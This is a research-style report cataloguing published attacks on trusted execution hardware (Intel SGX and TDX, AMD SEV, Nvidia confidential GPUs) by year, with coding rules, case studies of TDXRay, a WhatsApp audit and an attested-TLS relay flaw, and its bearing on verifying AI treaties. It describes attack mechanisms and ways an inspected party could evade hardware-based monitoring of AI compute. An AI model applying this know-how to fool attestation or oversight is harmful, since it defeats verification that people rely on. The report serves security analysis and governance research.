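# How often and how soon trusted execution hardware is broken: the public record by generation

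## What trusted execution hardware promises and how it has developed

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to protect code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator. TEEs matter most in cloud computing, where customers run software on someone else's servers. Ordinary encryption protects a customer's data on the disk and on the network, but the processor has to decrypt the data to work on them, and anyone who administers the server can then normally read them in memory. Chip makers offer TEEs as a solution to this problem and call the approach confidential computing.

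*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), by the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that attacks have regularly circumvented the protections of trusted execution hardware in the ten years since they emerged, and advises users to plan for further failures. Researchers have published many of these attacks, so they can be counted, dated and compared. Interpreting this public record requires knowing what each product was supposed to do, against whom, and from what date.

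### What a TEE does

Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022) surveyed trusted execution environment (TEE) designs and found no single accepted definition of a TEE, although the designs share most of their building blocks.

The basic promise is isolation. The processor blocks software outside the trusted execution environment from reading or changing what is inside. This applies even to the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that creates and runs virtual machines), which normally have access to everything. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single application, known as an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Such a confidential virtual machine can run existing software without a rewrite, which largely explains why cloud providers have moved towards it.

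Most of a server's memory sits on modules outside the processor chip, where the chip's internal isolation cannot protect data. TEEs for servers therefore encrypt data leaving the chip and decrypt them when they return. Intel (2026), a technical paper on memory protection, describes how the company's own chips do this. An encryption engine sits in the path to external memory, while data inside the chip, including in its caches, stay unencrypted. The processor derives the platform's main key from a random value that Intel fuses into each chip at the factory and a second value that changes with each reboot. Software has no access to the key. Intel acknowledges a weakness in the scheme. Under a given key, the same content at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who can watch the ciphertext change over time may compile a dictionary and work out predictable contents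 without learning the key.

This protection is of little use to customers who cannot tell whether it is active, so the hardware also provides measurement and attestation. It measures the software it loads by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. It then produces an attestation report, signed with a key held by the hardware, so that a remote party can check what software is running and on which platform version.

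The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for these guarantees to hold. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of server TEEs by Li, Yang and colleagues, divides it into the part that comes from the manufacturer and the part that runs inside the TEE, for which the software's developer is responsible. The division is less clear in practice. ANSSI observes that cloud providers often insert their own start-up firmware into a customer's confidential virtual machine, sometimes without making the code available for review.

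### One attestation, from launch to decision

Most trusted execution environments (TEEs) follow roughly the same procedure when a customer wants to send a decryption key to a confidential virtual machine on a rented server.

1. The provider's hypervisor copies the customer's software into memory and asks the processor to start it in protected mode. Nobody trusts the hypervisor at this point, and it may have loaded something else.
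2. A component under the manufacturer's control hashes the initial contents of memory. On AMD's chips this is a dedicated security processor.
3. The customer's verification software, the verifier, sends a fresh random number and requests a report. The component assembles the measurement, the processor model, the firmware versions, the security settings, the random number and usually a public key belonging to the new virtual machine. It signs the whole with the chip's attestation key.
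4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the manufacturer's root key. The random number rules out an old report.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with the value the customer expects, and the platform's security version number with the lowest number the customer will accept. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key over a channel secured with the public key in the report. Otherwise it refuses.

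In AMD's outline of the process, the owner of the virtual machine makes this last decision, and the provider has no say in it.

Manufacturers raise the security version number when they release a fix for a flaw in firmware or microcode (the updatable low-level code inside a processor), so that a verifier can tell patched machines from unpatched ones. This distinction is the basis of what the industry calls TCB recovery. The number is useful only to verifiers that check it, and ANSSI describes checking versions and options as tedious, error-prone work for experts. It also does not reflect flaws that the manufacturer does not know about or has decided not to fix. A fully up-to-date report is therefore evidence only that a machine has the released fixes.

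Measurement is limited because it captures only the state at launch. ANSSI points out that software can add memory pages after start-up, and no report will reflect them unless the customer's code checks each later component before running it. The hash may also be incomplete. Li and colleagues describe a case in which AMD's SEV-ES did not measure the addresses at which start-up code would sit in memory, so an attacker could rearrange that code without changing the measurement and then run arbitrary software.

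The most serious failure concerns the attestation key. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that whoever holds such a key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports for any software without possessing the chip. Every check in the procedure above would then succeed, and the customer would hand over the secret.

### The architectures and their dates

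The table lists the nine designs that make up most of the public record. A year marked "c." is the one commonly given, and anyone calculating from it should first confirm it against the vendor's launch notice.

| Architecture | Announced | First shipped | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | c. 2003 | by 2009 | A "secure world" beside the normal one on the same chip, without measurement for remote users |
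| Client SGX (Intel) | c. 2013 | 2015 | Enclaves for single applications on desktop processors, with remote attestation |
| Server ("Scalable") SGX (Intel) | c. 2020 | c. 2021 | Enclaves on multi-socket servers, with far more protected memory and a different form of memory protection |
| SEV (AMD) | 2016 | 2017 | Memory encryption for whole virtual machines |
| SEV-ES (AMD) | 2017 | 2017 or c. 2019 | Confidentiality for the virtual machine's processor registers |
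| SEV-SNP (AMD) | 2020 | 2021 | Integrity protection against a malicious hypervisor |
| TDX (Intel) | 2020 | c. 2023 | Intel's confidential virtual machines |
| Nvidia confidential GPU | c. 2022 | 2023 | Protection and attestation extended to an AI accelerator |
| Arm CCA | c. 2021 | 2025 | Confidential virtual machines ("Realms") on Arm processors |

Several of these dates come from a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, which lists client SGX with Intel's Skylake processors in 2015, the announcement of TDX in 2020 and Nvidia's H100 in 2023. It lists SEV under 2016, but AMD says it introduced SEV with its first EPYC server chips in 2017. The timeline presumably uses the date of the announcement, and AMD the date of the product. AMD (2020) described the design of SEV-SNP in a white paper that January. *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides by Singh, says support came with the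 third generation of EPYC in 2021.

SEV-ES is harder to date. A list of documents from AMD dates its white paper to February 2017, and Singh lists the feature in both the first and second EPYC generations, but a later AMD product brief appears to introduce it only with the second. This discrepancy shifts the starting point for any "time to first break" by about two years. SUSE's *Revision History* for its SEV-ES guide records a deprecation notice in March 2026.

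Chips with Arm CCA may be in service well before outsiders can examine them. *Announcing Cobalt 200* (Bilgin and Stemen, 2025) reported that Microsoft's Cobalt 200 chip implements CCA and that the first production servers using it were live in November 2025. When Microsoft opened a preview to customers in June 2026, its *New Azure Cobalt 200 VMs deliver 50% performance improvement* listed default memory encryption among the features but no confidential virtual machines. General availability followed in November 2026 (Nori, 2026, *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud*). An absence of published breaks in CCA hardware would therefore be weak evidence of its security at this stage.

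The purpose of the designs also shifted. Unmitigated Risk argues that Intel built SGX for desktop uses such as copy protection for films, and that its many weaknesses follow from moving it into clouds where strangers share a processor. The move helps explain why attackers would target SGX, since a cloud server holds far more worth stealing. It explains less well why the attacks were possible, because the owner of a desktop computer already controls all the software around the enclave and could have mounted many of the same attacks.

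Comparisons of vulnerability records need to distinguish architectures from processor generations. An architecture is a TEE design, such as SGX, SEV-SNP or TDX. A processor generation is a chip family that implements it, such as Skylake or Ice Lake. For example, an AMD security bulletin describes a microcode-loading flaw that endangers SEV-SNP guests, and lists four successive EPYC generations, Naples, Rome, Milan and Genoa, among the affected products. This is one break if counted by architecture but four if counted by generation, or perhaps two, since SEV-SNP only arrived with Milan.

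Generations of the same architecture can also be vulnerable to different attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes two physical attacks on SGX, Wiretap and Battering RAM, as specific to third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. Researchers then extended Wiretap to later Xeons with the newer DDR5. Vendors also change the protections, so AMD's SEV-SNP differs somewhat between chip generations. The AMD brief shows stronger 256-bit memory encryption starting with the fourth EPYC generation, and a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor starting with the fifth.

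### Three kinds of attacker

Schneider and colleagues distinguish seven types of adversary, from a neighbouring enclave to a laboratory that strips a chip layer by layer. Three broader types are enough for most of this report, and they differ mainly in how close the attacker has to get.

A privileged-software attacker controls all the software outside the TEE, including the operating system, the hypervisor and the boot firmware. The standard example is a rogue administrator, but it could also be an intruder with stolen administrator rights. Current server TEEs all promise to resist this attacker, but earlier ones did not fully do so. SEV and SEV-ES assumed a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", and only SEV-SNP treated it as hostile, according to *Threat Model*, documentation from the confidential-computing vendor enclaive. Demonstrations that a malicious hypervisor could defeat plain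 SEV therefore did not contradict AMD's claims.

Even current products do not guarantee availability, because whoever runs a server can switch it off. More importantly, both surveys report that commercial vendors typically exclude side channels, which are indirect traces, such as timing or cache use, from which an observer can infer secrets. A vendor's threat model may therefore cover an attacker but exclude the method the attacker uses, in which case the flaw may receive neither an identifier nor a fix.

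A board-level attacker has physical access to the server and can read or alter the signals between processor and memory. The usual tool is an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Vendors' statements about this attacker have been hard to reconcile. In a white paper on TDX, Intel offered protection from "most software-based attacks and many hardware-based attacks". Its 2026 paper is more exact. It rates confidentiality against physical attacks as partial, integrity as absent or partial depending on the mode, and protection against replay of old memory contents as absent. Intel's 2025 announcement kept to its earlier position that interposer attacks are out of scope.

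Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that AMD and Nvidia exclude physical attacks too, and that none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent. Careless customers were not the only ones confused, since Li and colleagues had described TEEs as protecting data even from direct physical attacks on the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is the very threat these products are supposed to meet. That is hard to dispute for a customer who distrusts the company that owns the building, whatever the documentation says. A record limited to attacks that vendors promised to stop would omit some of the attacks that matter most to such a customer.

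An invasive attacker tampers with the chip itself, by removing layers of the package or by disturbing the chip's voltage and clock signals to cause an exploitable error. Schneider and colleagues noted in 2022 that no TEE design defended against this kind of attacker.

ANSSI adds one more party, the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain who can copy the secret keys. No TEE can protect against such a party, because all of a TEE's guarantees depend on those keys.

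### Why the record matters for agreements on AI

Governments that agreed to restrict the development of advanced AI would need ways to check what runs in each other's data centres, and some proposals rely on TEEs to do this without exposing private data. With a TEE, an inspector could verify a signed report instead of taking the operator's word. Companies are also starting to use TEEs for AI. Google's first confidential AI accelerator, announced in November 2026, depends on an AMD host processor and its SEV technology, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. The security record of ordinary server processors is therefore directly relevant to AI hardware.

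Conditions under an agreement are considerably harsher than under a cloud contract. The inspected party owns the machines and has physical access from the start, so the central threat is physical attack, which is the main thing vendors exclude from their protections. Gloria Z considers it relatively easy for a state in this position to extract keys through the memory bus, and adds that the state may also have influence over the chip maker that holds the root keys. Even for a much milder situation, ANSSI advises users not to rely on confidential computing where the provider may be hostile.

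Small failures could also matter. An attestation covers one workload, and the operator could start a second, unmonitored one on the same machine. Gloria Z roughly calculates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in one draft treaty, in about 100 days.

An agreement would also have to rely for years on chips already installed, while researchers and intelligence services continued to study them. An update and a higher version number could repair some of the failures in that period, but not all. According to Unmitigated Risk, in March 2026 a researcher extracted a root SGX key from Intel's Gemini Lake chips, and no patch can replace that key because it sits in hardware fuses.

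## Building the catalogue: which sources to use and what counts as a break

Nobody keeps a complete public list of TEE breaks. Academic surveys, company notices and vulnerability databases each cover part of the record and use different units of counting. An analyst has to merge these sources into one catalogue, with fixed rules for what to include, before measuring a rate or comparing two chips.

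### What each source covers and misses

The most useful survey for Intel's SGX is *SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues. Its main table covers published attacks up to Downfall in 2023 in 29 rows, each giving what leaks and whether Intel or the enclave's developer has to respond. The survey also maps attacks to processors and measures patch delays, but it leaves out AMD's designs and TDX. *Security Vulnerabilities of SGX and Countermeasures*, by Fei, Yan and colleagues (July 2021), also covers SGX and adds criteria for rating each attack's risk and each countermeasure's value. It helps to classify older attacks but is too old to support a current count.

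Li and colleagues' 2024 survey covers more designs. Its appendix has 52 rows, 31 on SGX and 21 on AMD's SEV family, but none on TDX or Arm CCA. It doesn't list dates, so an analyst must look them up paper by paper. The survey excludes Arm TrustZone because remote users cannot verify what it runs, and refers to Cerdeira and colleagues' 2020 study of TrustZone-based systems. A catalogue based only on the server surveys will therefore have no TrustZone entries, which is not evidence that TrustZone is secure.

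Row counts from different surveys are not comparable. *SGX.Fail* puts six cache-attack papers in one row, whereas Li and colleagues give five such papers a row each.

*An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) is a report for software architects at the Estonian company Cybernetica. It describes representative attacks and is not a full count. It is useful mainly for its change log, which lists the additions in each version since December 2021. For example, ÆPIC Leak and SmashEx were added in January 2023, and TDXdown in February 2025. These dates prove only that an attack was public by then.

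Community lists are easy to consult but contain little information. Enarx, an open-source project for running software in TEEs, publishes a list called *Vulnerabilities and Attacks*, which has eight entries for SGX hardware and one for AMD. The list is labelled a work in progress, and its field for fixes is mostly blank. Its date for Load Value Injection, March 2019, looks a year early. One SGX entry covers malware hidden inside an enclave, which is a misuse of the enclave rather than a break. Other volunteer tables list failure modes, such as memory replay, without dates. These lists are useful for checking whether a classification has gaps, but not for building a time series.

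Vendor notices are the best evidence of which products are affected, what fixes are available and what position the vendor takes, but they cover only the issues the vendor chose to answer. Security audits find faults that academics may never publish, but their scope also needs checking. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), Google's review of TDX 1.5, used purpose-built tools on real hardware but excluded leaks of memory access patterns. It is therefore not evidence that TDX was free of such leaks, and other researchers published a serious one within months.

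CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records are public identifiers for individual flaws, usually with a severity score from 0 to 10. They are useful for cross-checking names and dates but are a poor unit for counting breaks.

### A coding procedure

Each entry needs seven fields.

| Field | What to record | Rule in case of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure date | The first day on which outsiders could read what the attack does | Keep the date on which researchers told the vendor in a separate column |
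| Architecture | SGX, SEV-SNP, TDX and so on | Leave it empty if the fault lies in a protocol or in one customer's software |
| Processor generations | Chips that researchers tested, and chips that the vendor lists as affected | Keep the two lists apart |
| Attacker | Privileged software, board-level or invasive | Choose the weakest attacker for whom the demonstration worked |
| Kind of break | Access-pattern leak, data break or attestation break | Ask how the attacker obtained the secret, and ignore how valuable it was |
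| Vendor's ruling | Accepted, left to application developers, out of scope, or none found | Date the ruling, since vendors revise them |
| Repair | Update, change to the application, new hardware only, or none | Judge the underlying flaw, and ignore fixes to the demonstration alone |

The field for the kind of break needs the most care. An attack that lets the attacker forge the hardware's reports counts as an attestation break, the gravest category, even if it began as something milder. Foreshadow, disclosed in 2018, belongs here because it let attackers read enclave memory and, through it, Intel's attestation keys. If forgery isn't possible, the category depends on whether the attacker read or altered the contents directly or had to infer them. Attacks that infer keys from a chip's power consumption or clock frequency fit none of the definitions exactly, but they are best coded with the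 access-pattern leaks because the attacker still works from indirect traces.

Some cases need further rules:

- **Several papers on one root cause.** Make one entry, dated by the earliest paper, and list the others under it. *SGX.Fail* does this for RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout, three attacks that sample data in transit through a processor's internal buffers. A practical test is whether a single repair would stop them all.
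- **One paper with several flaws or CVEs.** Apply the same test. TDXdown was a single paper, but Intel fixed one of its flaws in an update and left the other to applications, as heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions* reported. Two outcomes make two entries.
- **An attack that defeats an earlier fix.** Make a new entry and link it to the old one. *TDXploit* describes how an attacker can predict and manipulate TDX's defence against single-stepping, the technique of running a protected program one instruction at a time. The failure of that defence is a separate event from the flaw it was meant to cure.
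- **One flaw on two vendors' chips.** Make one entry for each architecture, because each vendor has to repair its own product, and give both the same root-cause label. The catalogue can then report either total.
- **Bugs in an enclave's own code.** Put them on a separate sheet. SGX does not promise to protect a program from its own memory errors. The exception is code that the vendor supplies as part of the trusted computing base. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that Intel is itself an enclave developer, since it wrote the enclaves that provision keys and sign attestation reports. A bug in one of those counts against the architecture.

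Three findings that became public in 2026 show what these rules do in practice.

### TDXRay: a mild kind of break with serious effects

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines what a malicious host can learn about a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX. The host cannot read the machine's memory, but it still manages that memory and shares the processor's caches with the machine. The paper identifies four signals that leak as a result. Together they give a trace of memory accesses accurate to 64 bytes, without the victim's cooperation.

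The researchers applied this to a chatbot. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer converts the text into numbers by looking up each word or part of a word in a table. The locations it reads in the table depend on the text, so a trace of them reveals the prompt. From a single trace, the researchers reconstructed prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. A confidential GPU doesn't prevent this, because tokenization normally runs on the main processor before the GPU receives anything.

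Under the coding rules, this is an access-pattern leak, and Hornetz and colleagues stress that they read no encrypted memory directly. But the category describes the mechanism and is a poor guide to the harm here. A user whose prompt leaks almost word for word is hardly better off because the operator inferred it rather than read it. The catalogue should note severity separately.

Intel's ruling follows the usual exclusion of side channels. In its announcement of 2 April 2026, *TDXRay*, Intel wrote that software inside the TEE can mitigate the attack by following the company's guidance for developers. It named no CVE. The researchers built such a mitigation, a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same for every input, and found the slowdown acceptable. *OTRO* (2026) explores a similar approach. But this protects only the tokenizer, and any other program whose memory accesses depend on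 secrets needs its own rewrite. The researchers conclude that removing the cache signals altogether would require hardware changes.

Two coding decisions remain: the disclosure date and the number of entries. The researchers notified Intel and several AI companies in November 2025, and the CISPA research centre dates the conference paper to 18 May 2026. The better disclosure date is 2 April, because Intel's announcement already referred to a published paper. The four signals could arguably be counted as several entries, since one of the proposed hardware changes would remove only two of them. A single entry is better for now, because Intel gave one ruling and no separate repairs exist.

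### The WhatsApp audit: 28 issues, none of them a hardware break

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users apply AI features, such as summaries, to encrypted messages. It runs on AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's confidential GPUs, which is meant to prevent Meta from reading the messages. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. Six consultants did the review in February 2025. The final report is dated August 2025 and became public in April 2026.

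Several of the serious issues were mistakes in using attestation. The audited system left out the random number that rules out old reports, so an attacker who compromised one protected machine once could have presented its report and keys to users indefinitely. The WhatsApp client also accepted the patch level the firmware reported without checking it against AMD's signed certificate, so compromised old firmware could have passed as new.

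Other issues arose from data the system loaded without measuring it. A Meta insider could have altered the configuration so that the protected machine ran hostile code, or supplied false descriptions of hardware to gain access to protected memory. The attestation report would have looked correct in both cases.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes issues whose effects resemble data breaks, although AMD's hardware worked as AMD had specified. It calls them gaps in implementation and deployment, and says other deployments are likely to repeat them. They belong on a separate deployment sheet because they affect whether a whole service is safe, but not how SEV-SNP compares with TDX.

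Even on that sheet, a count of 28 is high because it includes 12 informational items, such as the possibility that quantum computers might one day affect the encryption. One high-severity issue was that outsiders could not rebuild the software images from source, which hinders inspection but exposes no data. The count also depends on how long the auditors worked, in this case 12 engineer-weeks. NCC Group (2025) audited the same system in the same period, so adding the two reports' totals would count some faults twice.

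In Issue 26, the auditors warned that tokenization might leak user data through the processor's caches, a class of leak that TDXRay later demonstrated on Intel's chips. The firm's index of the findings rates the issue as informational. The warning does not go on the hardware sheet, because only a public demonstration counts as a break, but it deserves a cross-reference. It shows that specialists knew of the danger at least a year before anyone published the attack, and that a catalogue of demonstrations will lag behind what experts suspect.

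### The relay weakness in attested TLS: genuine reports, wrong machine

Attested TLS combines TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, with attestation, so that a client can check that the encrypted connection ends inside a genuine TEE. Many designs exchange the attestation report while the connection is being set up. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines seven ways of tying the report to the connection in such designs. Using ProVerif, a tool that checks protocols mathematically, it proves that none of the seven prevents a relay attack.

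In a relay attack, the adversary sits between the client and a genuine TEE. It forwards the client's challenge to the TEE and returns the valid report. The client accepts the report and then encrypts its secrets to the adversary. If only a random number ties the report to the connection, forwarding that number is enough, as Sardar showed in slides from July 2026. Designs that also include the server's public key are harder to attack because the adversary needs the matching private key, a condition that also appears in Vulners' record *CVE-2026-33697*.

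Researchers disagree about how hard it is to get that key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, the key can leak only through a physical attack, and recommends proof that the machine is in a trustworthy organization's building. Sardar and colleagues maintain that physical access is unnecessary, because the key may also leak through a software bug or come from a faulty random number generator. The WhatsApp audit supports their view. According to Trail of Bits, an insider who controlled only the hypervisor could have used the false device descriptions to expose encryption keys in the protected machine's memory.

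The WhatsApp case also shows that a repair can fix one flaw and miss a related one. Meta fixed the missing freshness check by including a random number from each connection in the report. This prevents attackers from reusing old reports, but it doesn't stop relay attacks, which use new ones. Sardar and colleagues list Meta's updated design among those that fail, and in September 2026 they still considered it vulnerable.

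Press coverage, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), presented the finding as a possible fundamental flaw in confidential computing. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* replies that the fault lies in one way of binding attestation to a connection. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software and has an interest in this reading, but the evidence favours it. The weakness appears on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, according to Vulners, and nobody forged an attestation report. The proposed fixes also don't change the chips. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection is complete. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, instead attest that the server's temporary key originated inside the protected machine, and hold back traffic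 until the check succeeds.

The finding is therefore a protocol fault, not an attestation break as defined here. The result may be just as bad for the client, since the attacker gets the secret either way. The remedy differs because new software can fix a bad protocol but cannot make an attestation key secret again once it has leaked from the hardware.

### How the total changes

The table gives the full coding of the three cases.

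| | TDXRay | WhatsApp audit | Attested TLS relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure date | 2 April 2026 | April 2026 | 27 February 2026 |
| Architecture | TDX | None | None |
| Processor generations | Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids, Granite Rapids | None | None |
| Attacker | Privileged software | Mostly insiders with control of the host | Network attacker, in some designs with a leaked key |
| Kind | Access-pattern leak | Deployment faults | Protocol fault |
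| Ruling | Left to application developers | Meta resolved 16, partly resolved 4 and left 8 | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys issued advisories |
| Repair | Change to each application; new hardware for the cause | Update to the service | Different protocol |
| Items in the raw record | 1 | 28 | 14 |
| Hardware breaks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data or attestation breaks of hardware | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw record contains 43 items. Only one is a break of a TEE architecture, or three if breaks are counted by processor generation. If only data and attestation breaks count, the total is zero.

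The surveys shrink less. Of the 29 rows in *SGX.Fail*, 12 are access-pattern leaks, two are inferences from power or frequency, and three are bugs in an enclave's own code. That leaves 12 data or attestation breaks, about two-fifths of the list. In Li and colleagues' table, 22 of the 52 rows are side channels, which leaves 30. A strict coder would also remove one row that affects only availability, by locking up the processor, and two that rest on AMD's own account of weaknesses in its design, for which the table cites no published demonstration. That would leave 27, and merging papers with the same root cause would reduce the count further.

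Whether to use the wide or the narrow total depends on the purpose. Someone who runs a chatbot on TDX needs a total that includes access-pattern leaks. Attestation breaks matter most to someone who relies on signed reports from a party they distrust, and one such break may be worse for them than dozens of leaks. Any published total should state which kinds of break it includes.

### Why CVE counts mislead in both directions

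CVE counts are too low where vendors have ruled an attack out of scope. Intel's announcement lists no CVE for TDXRay, and Sardar and colleagues, in comparing their finding with others, list none for Wiretap or TEE.fail. Both are physical attacks that recovered attestation keys, so a CVE count omits some of the most serious breaks.

The same counts are too high where one problem receives several identifiers, or where an identifier covers a flaw with no demonstrated break. BreakFAST, for example, appears in the same comparison with two CVEs. CVE-2025-62626 covers a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. Sardar and colleagues cite it as a possible route to weak keys, but acknowledge that it does not establish a compromise of AMD's security processor or of any particular attested TLS product.

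The relay weakness shows both errors. CVE-2026-33697 names only Cocos AI, although the same design fault affects other products, so counting CVEs understates how many are affected. Sardar and colleagues' list has 14 published entries, but three of them describe the original Cocos AI flaw: an advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub, the CVE, and a copy in the European Union's vulnerability database. Seven more belong to one company, Privasys, which issued separate advisories for separate components. Some of the 14 may reflect distinct coding errors, so an analyst has to read each entry before merging any.

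Severity scores do not solve the problem. They depend heavily on how easily an attacker can reach the target, so network flaws tend to score higher than physical ones, and Wiretap and TEE.fail have no score. Sardar and colleagues take their CVE's score of 7.5, against 5.3 for BadRAM (an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP using manipulated memory modules), as a sign that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing, but the comparison does not support that conclusion.

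The distortion is worst in comparisons between vendors. A company that assigns a CVE to an attack it considers marginal will look less secure than one that answers a similar attack with an announcement that has no CVE. CVE numbers are still worth keeping as a column in the catalogue because they help to find duplicates and vendor documents.

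## Counting breaks per year

Under the coding rules, the public record from January 2017 to November 2026 contains 46 data or attestation breaks of SGX, AMD's SEV family and TDX, and none that is clearly a break of Nvidia's confidential GPUs. The yearly total has no trend from 2018 to 2025, then jumps in 2026. Much of the jump comes from research at one university and from single attacks that work on several products, so it is weak evidence that the hardware is getting worse.

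### The annual count

The table is this reference's own count, made under the coding rules above. Each attack has one entry for every architecture it defeats, and a preprint counts as first publication. "SEV family" combines SEV, SEV-ES and SEV-SNP. The count leaves out protocol and deployment faults, attacks that only crash the machine, and bugs in enclave software, such as SmashEx and SIGY. It also leaves out faults that auditors reported without publishing a named attack, such as those in Google's review of TDX, so the TDX column is a minimum.

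| Year | SGX | SEV family | TDX | Data and attestation breaks | Access-pattern leaks (counted separately) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | None | Not on sale | 0 | SGX: cache attacks, MemJam |
| 2018 | SgxPectre, Foreshadow | SEVered | Not on sale | 3 | SGX: BranchScope, Nemesis |
| 2019 | RIDL/ZombieLoad, Plundervolt | Invalid-curve attack, unprotected I/O, SEVerESt, key extraction through firmware bugs | Not on sale | 6 | SGX: MicroScope, Membuster |
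| 2020 | LVI, CacheOut/SGAxe, CrossTalk, VoltPillager | SEVurity, CrossLine | Not on sale | 6 | SGX: CopyCat, Frontal, PLATYPUS |
| 2021 | None | undeSErVed Trust, SEVerity, One Glitch, TLB Poisoning | Not on sale | 4 | SEV: CipherLeaks |
| 2022 | MMIO Stale Data, ÆPIC Leak | None | Not on sale | 2 | None |
| 2023 | PMFault, Downfall | CacheWarp | None | 3 | SEV: SEV-Step, PwrLeak |
| 2024 | None | Heckler, WeSee, BadRAM | Heckler | 4 | SEV: CounterSEVeillance; TDX: TDXdown (two entries) |
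| 2025 | Battering RAM, WireTap | EntrySign, Battering RAM, RMPocalypse, TEE.fail | TEE.fail | 7 | SGX: AEX-NStep; SEV: Heracles; TDX: TDXploit |
| 2026 (to November) | Gemini Lake root key, DDRop | StackWarp, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus, Milan root seed, DDRop, Mior, Skyfall | DDRop | 11 | TDX: TDXRay |
| **Total** | **16** | **27** | **3** | **46** | **19** |

Some of these entries could reasonably be counted differently. WireTap and TEE.fail share one SGX entry because both exploit memory encryption that turns identical contents into identical ciphertext. Battering RAM and DDRop both exploit the lack of any guarantee that memory holds the latest value. They have separate entries because the newer DDR5 memory blocks the address-swapping trick behind Battering RAM, and DDRop gets around that (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

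A new architecture does not count as a repair here. SEV-SNP removed the weakness that several attacks on plain SEV had exploited, and counting it as a single repair would merge perhaps four or five of the entries from 2018 to 2021 into one.

CipherLeaks and Heracles count as leaks here because both infer memory contents from ciphertext, much as other attacks infer them from power consumption. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde call Heracles a chosen-plaintext attack, and someone who gives more weight to the outcome might count it as a data break instead. The date and category of the Staleus entry are both provisional.

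The leak column is less complete than the others. For example, the change log by Kisand and Randmets lists AVX-TSCHA and PowSpectre, which are not in the table.

### How the total compares with other counts

Hurst (2026), in *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, puts the total at over 50 distinct attacks on TEE platforms from 2017 to spring 2026, or five or six a year. To compare the table fairly with that figure, we have to add the leaks to it and count each attack once, however many products it affects. The table then contains 59 attacks, 52 of them public by early April 2026. The close match is partly luck, since the two counts may not cover the same products or merge papers in the same way.

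The academic surveys give similar totals for the years they cover. *SGX.Fail* lists 12 data or attestation breaks, the same number as the SGX column here by the end of 2023. The table by Li and colleagues lists 27 for SGX and SEV before related papers are merged, compared with 24 here by the same date. The individual breaks on each list may differ.

A survey that ends in a busy year can mislead anyone who extrapolates from it. Nilsson, Nikbakht Bideh and Brorsson gathered all the SGX attacks they knew of in *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020), and 2020 was the busiest year in the SGX column. Researchers published eight SGX breaks in the three years from 2018 to 2020, but only eight more in almost six years after that.

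### Rates and their uncertainty

SGX has been on sale much longer than TDX, so comparing their totals fairly means dividing each by exposure time. Exposure starts in January 2017 for SGX, which was already on sale by then, and in the middle of the launch year for the others. It ends on 30 November 2026.

These rates are based on small counts, and a Poisson model can express how uncertain they are. The model assumes that breaks occur independently at a constant average rate. If the true rate is λ breaks a year, the probability of seeing exactly *k* breaks in *T* years is (λT)^*k* e^(−λT) / *k*!. Even at a steady rate, some years will have no breaks and others several. The 95% interval contains the values of λ that are reasonably compatible with the observed count.

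| Architecture | Breaks | Exposure (years) | Breaks per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 16 | 9.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.6 |
| SEV family | 27 | 9.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 to 4.2 |
| SEV-SNP only | 17 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 1.8 to 5.0 |
| TDX | 3 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| Nvidia confidential GPU | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 to 1.1 |

Adding the access-pattern leaks raises the rates to 2.6 a year for SGX, 3.4 for the SEV family and 2.0 for TDX. The increase is largest for TDX, where leaks outnumber the more serious breaks.

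Since mid-2023, researchers have published 16 data or attestation breaks of SEV-SNP and three of TDX. If the two rates were equal, a gap this large would very rarely occur by chance. But the gap could reflect how much attention each product received as well as its design. Over the same period, each product had four leaks.

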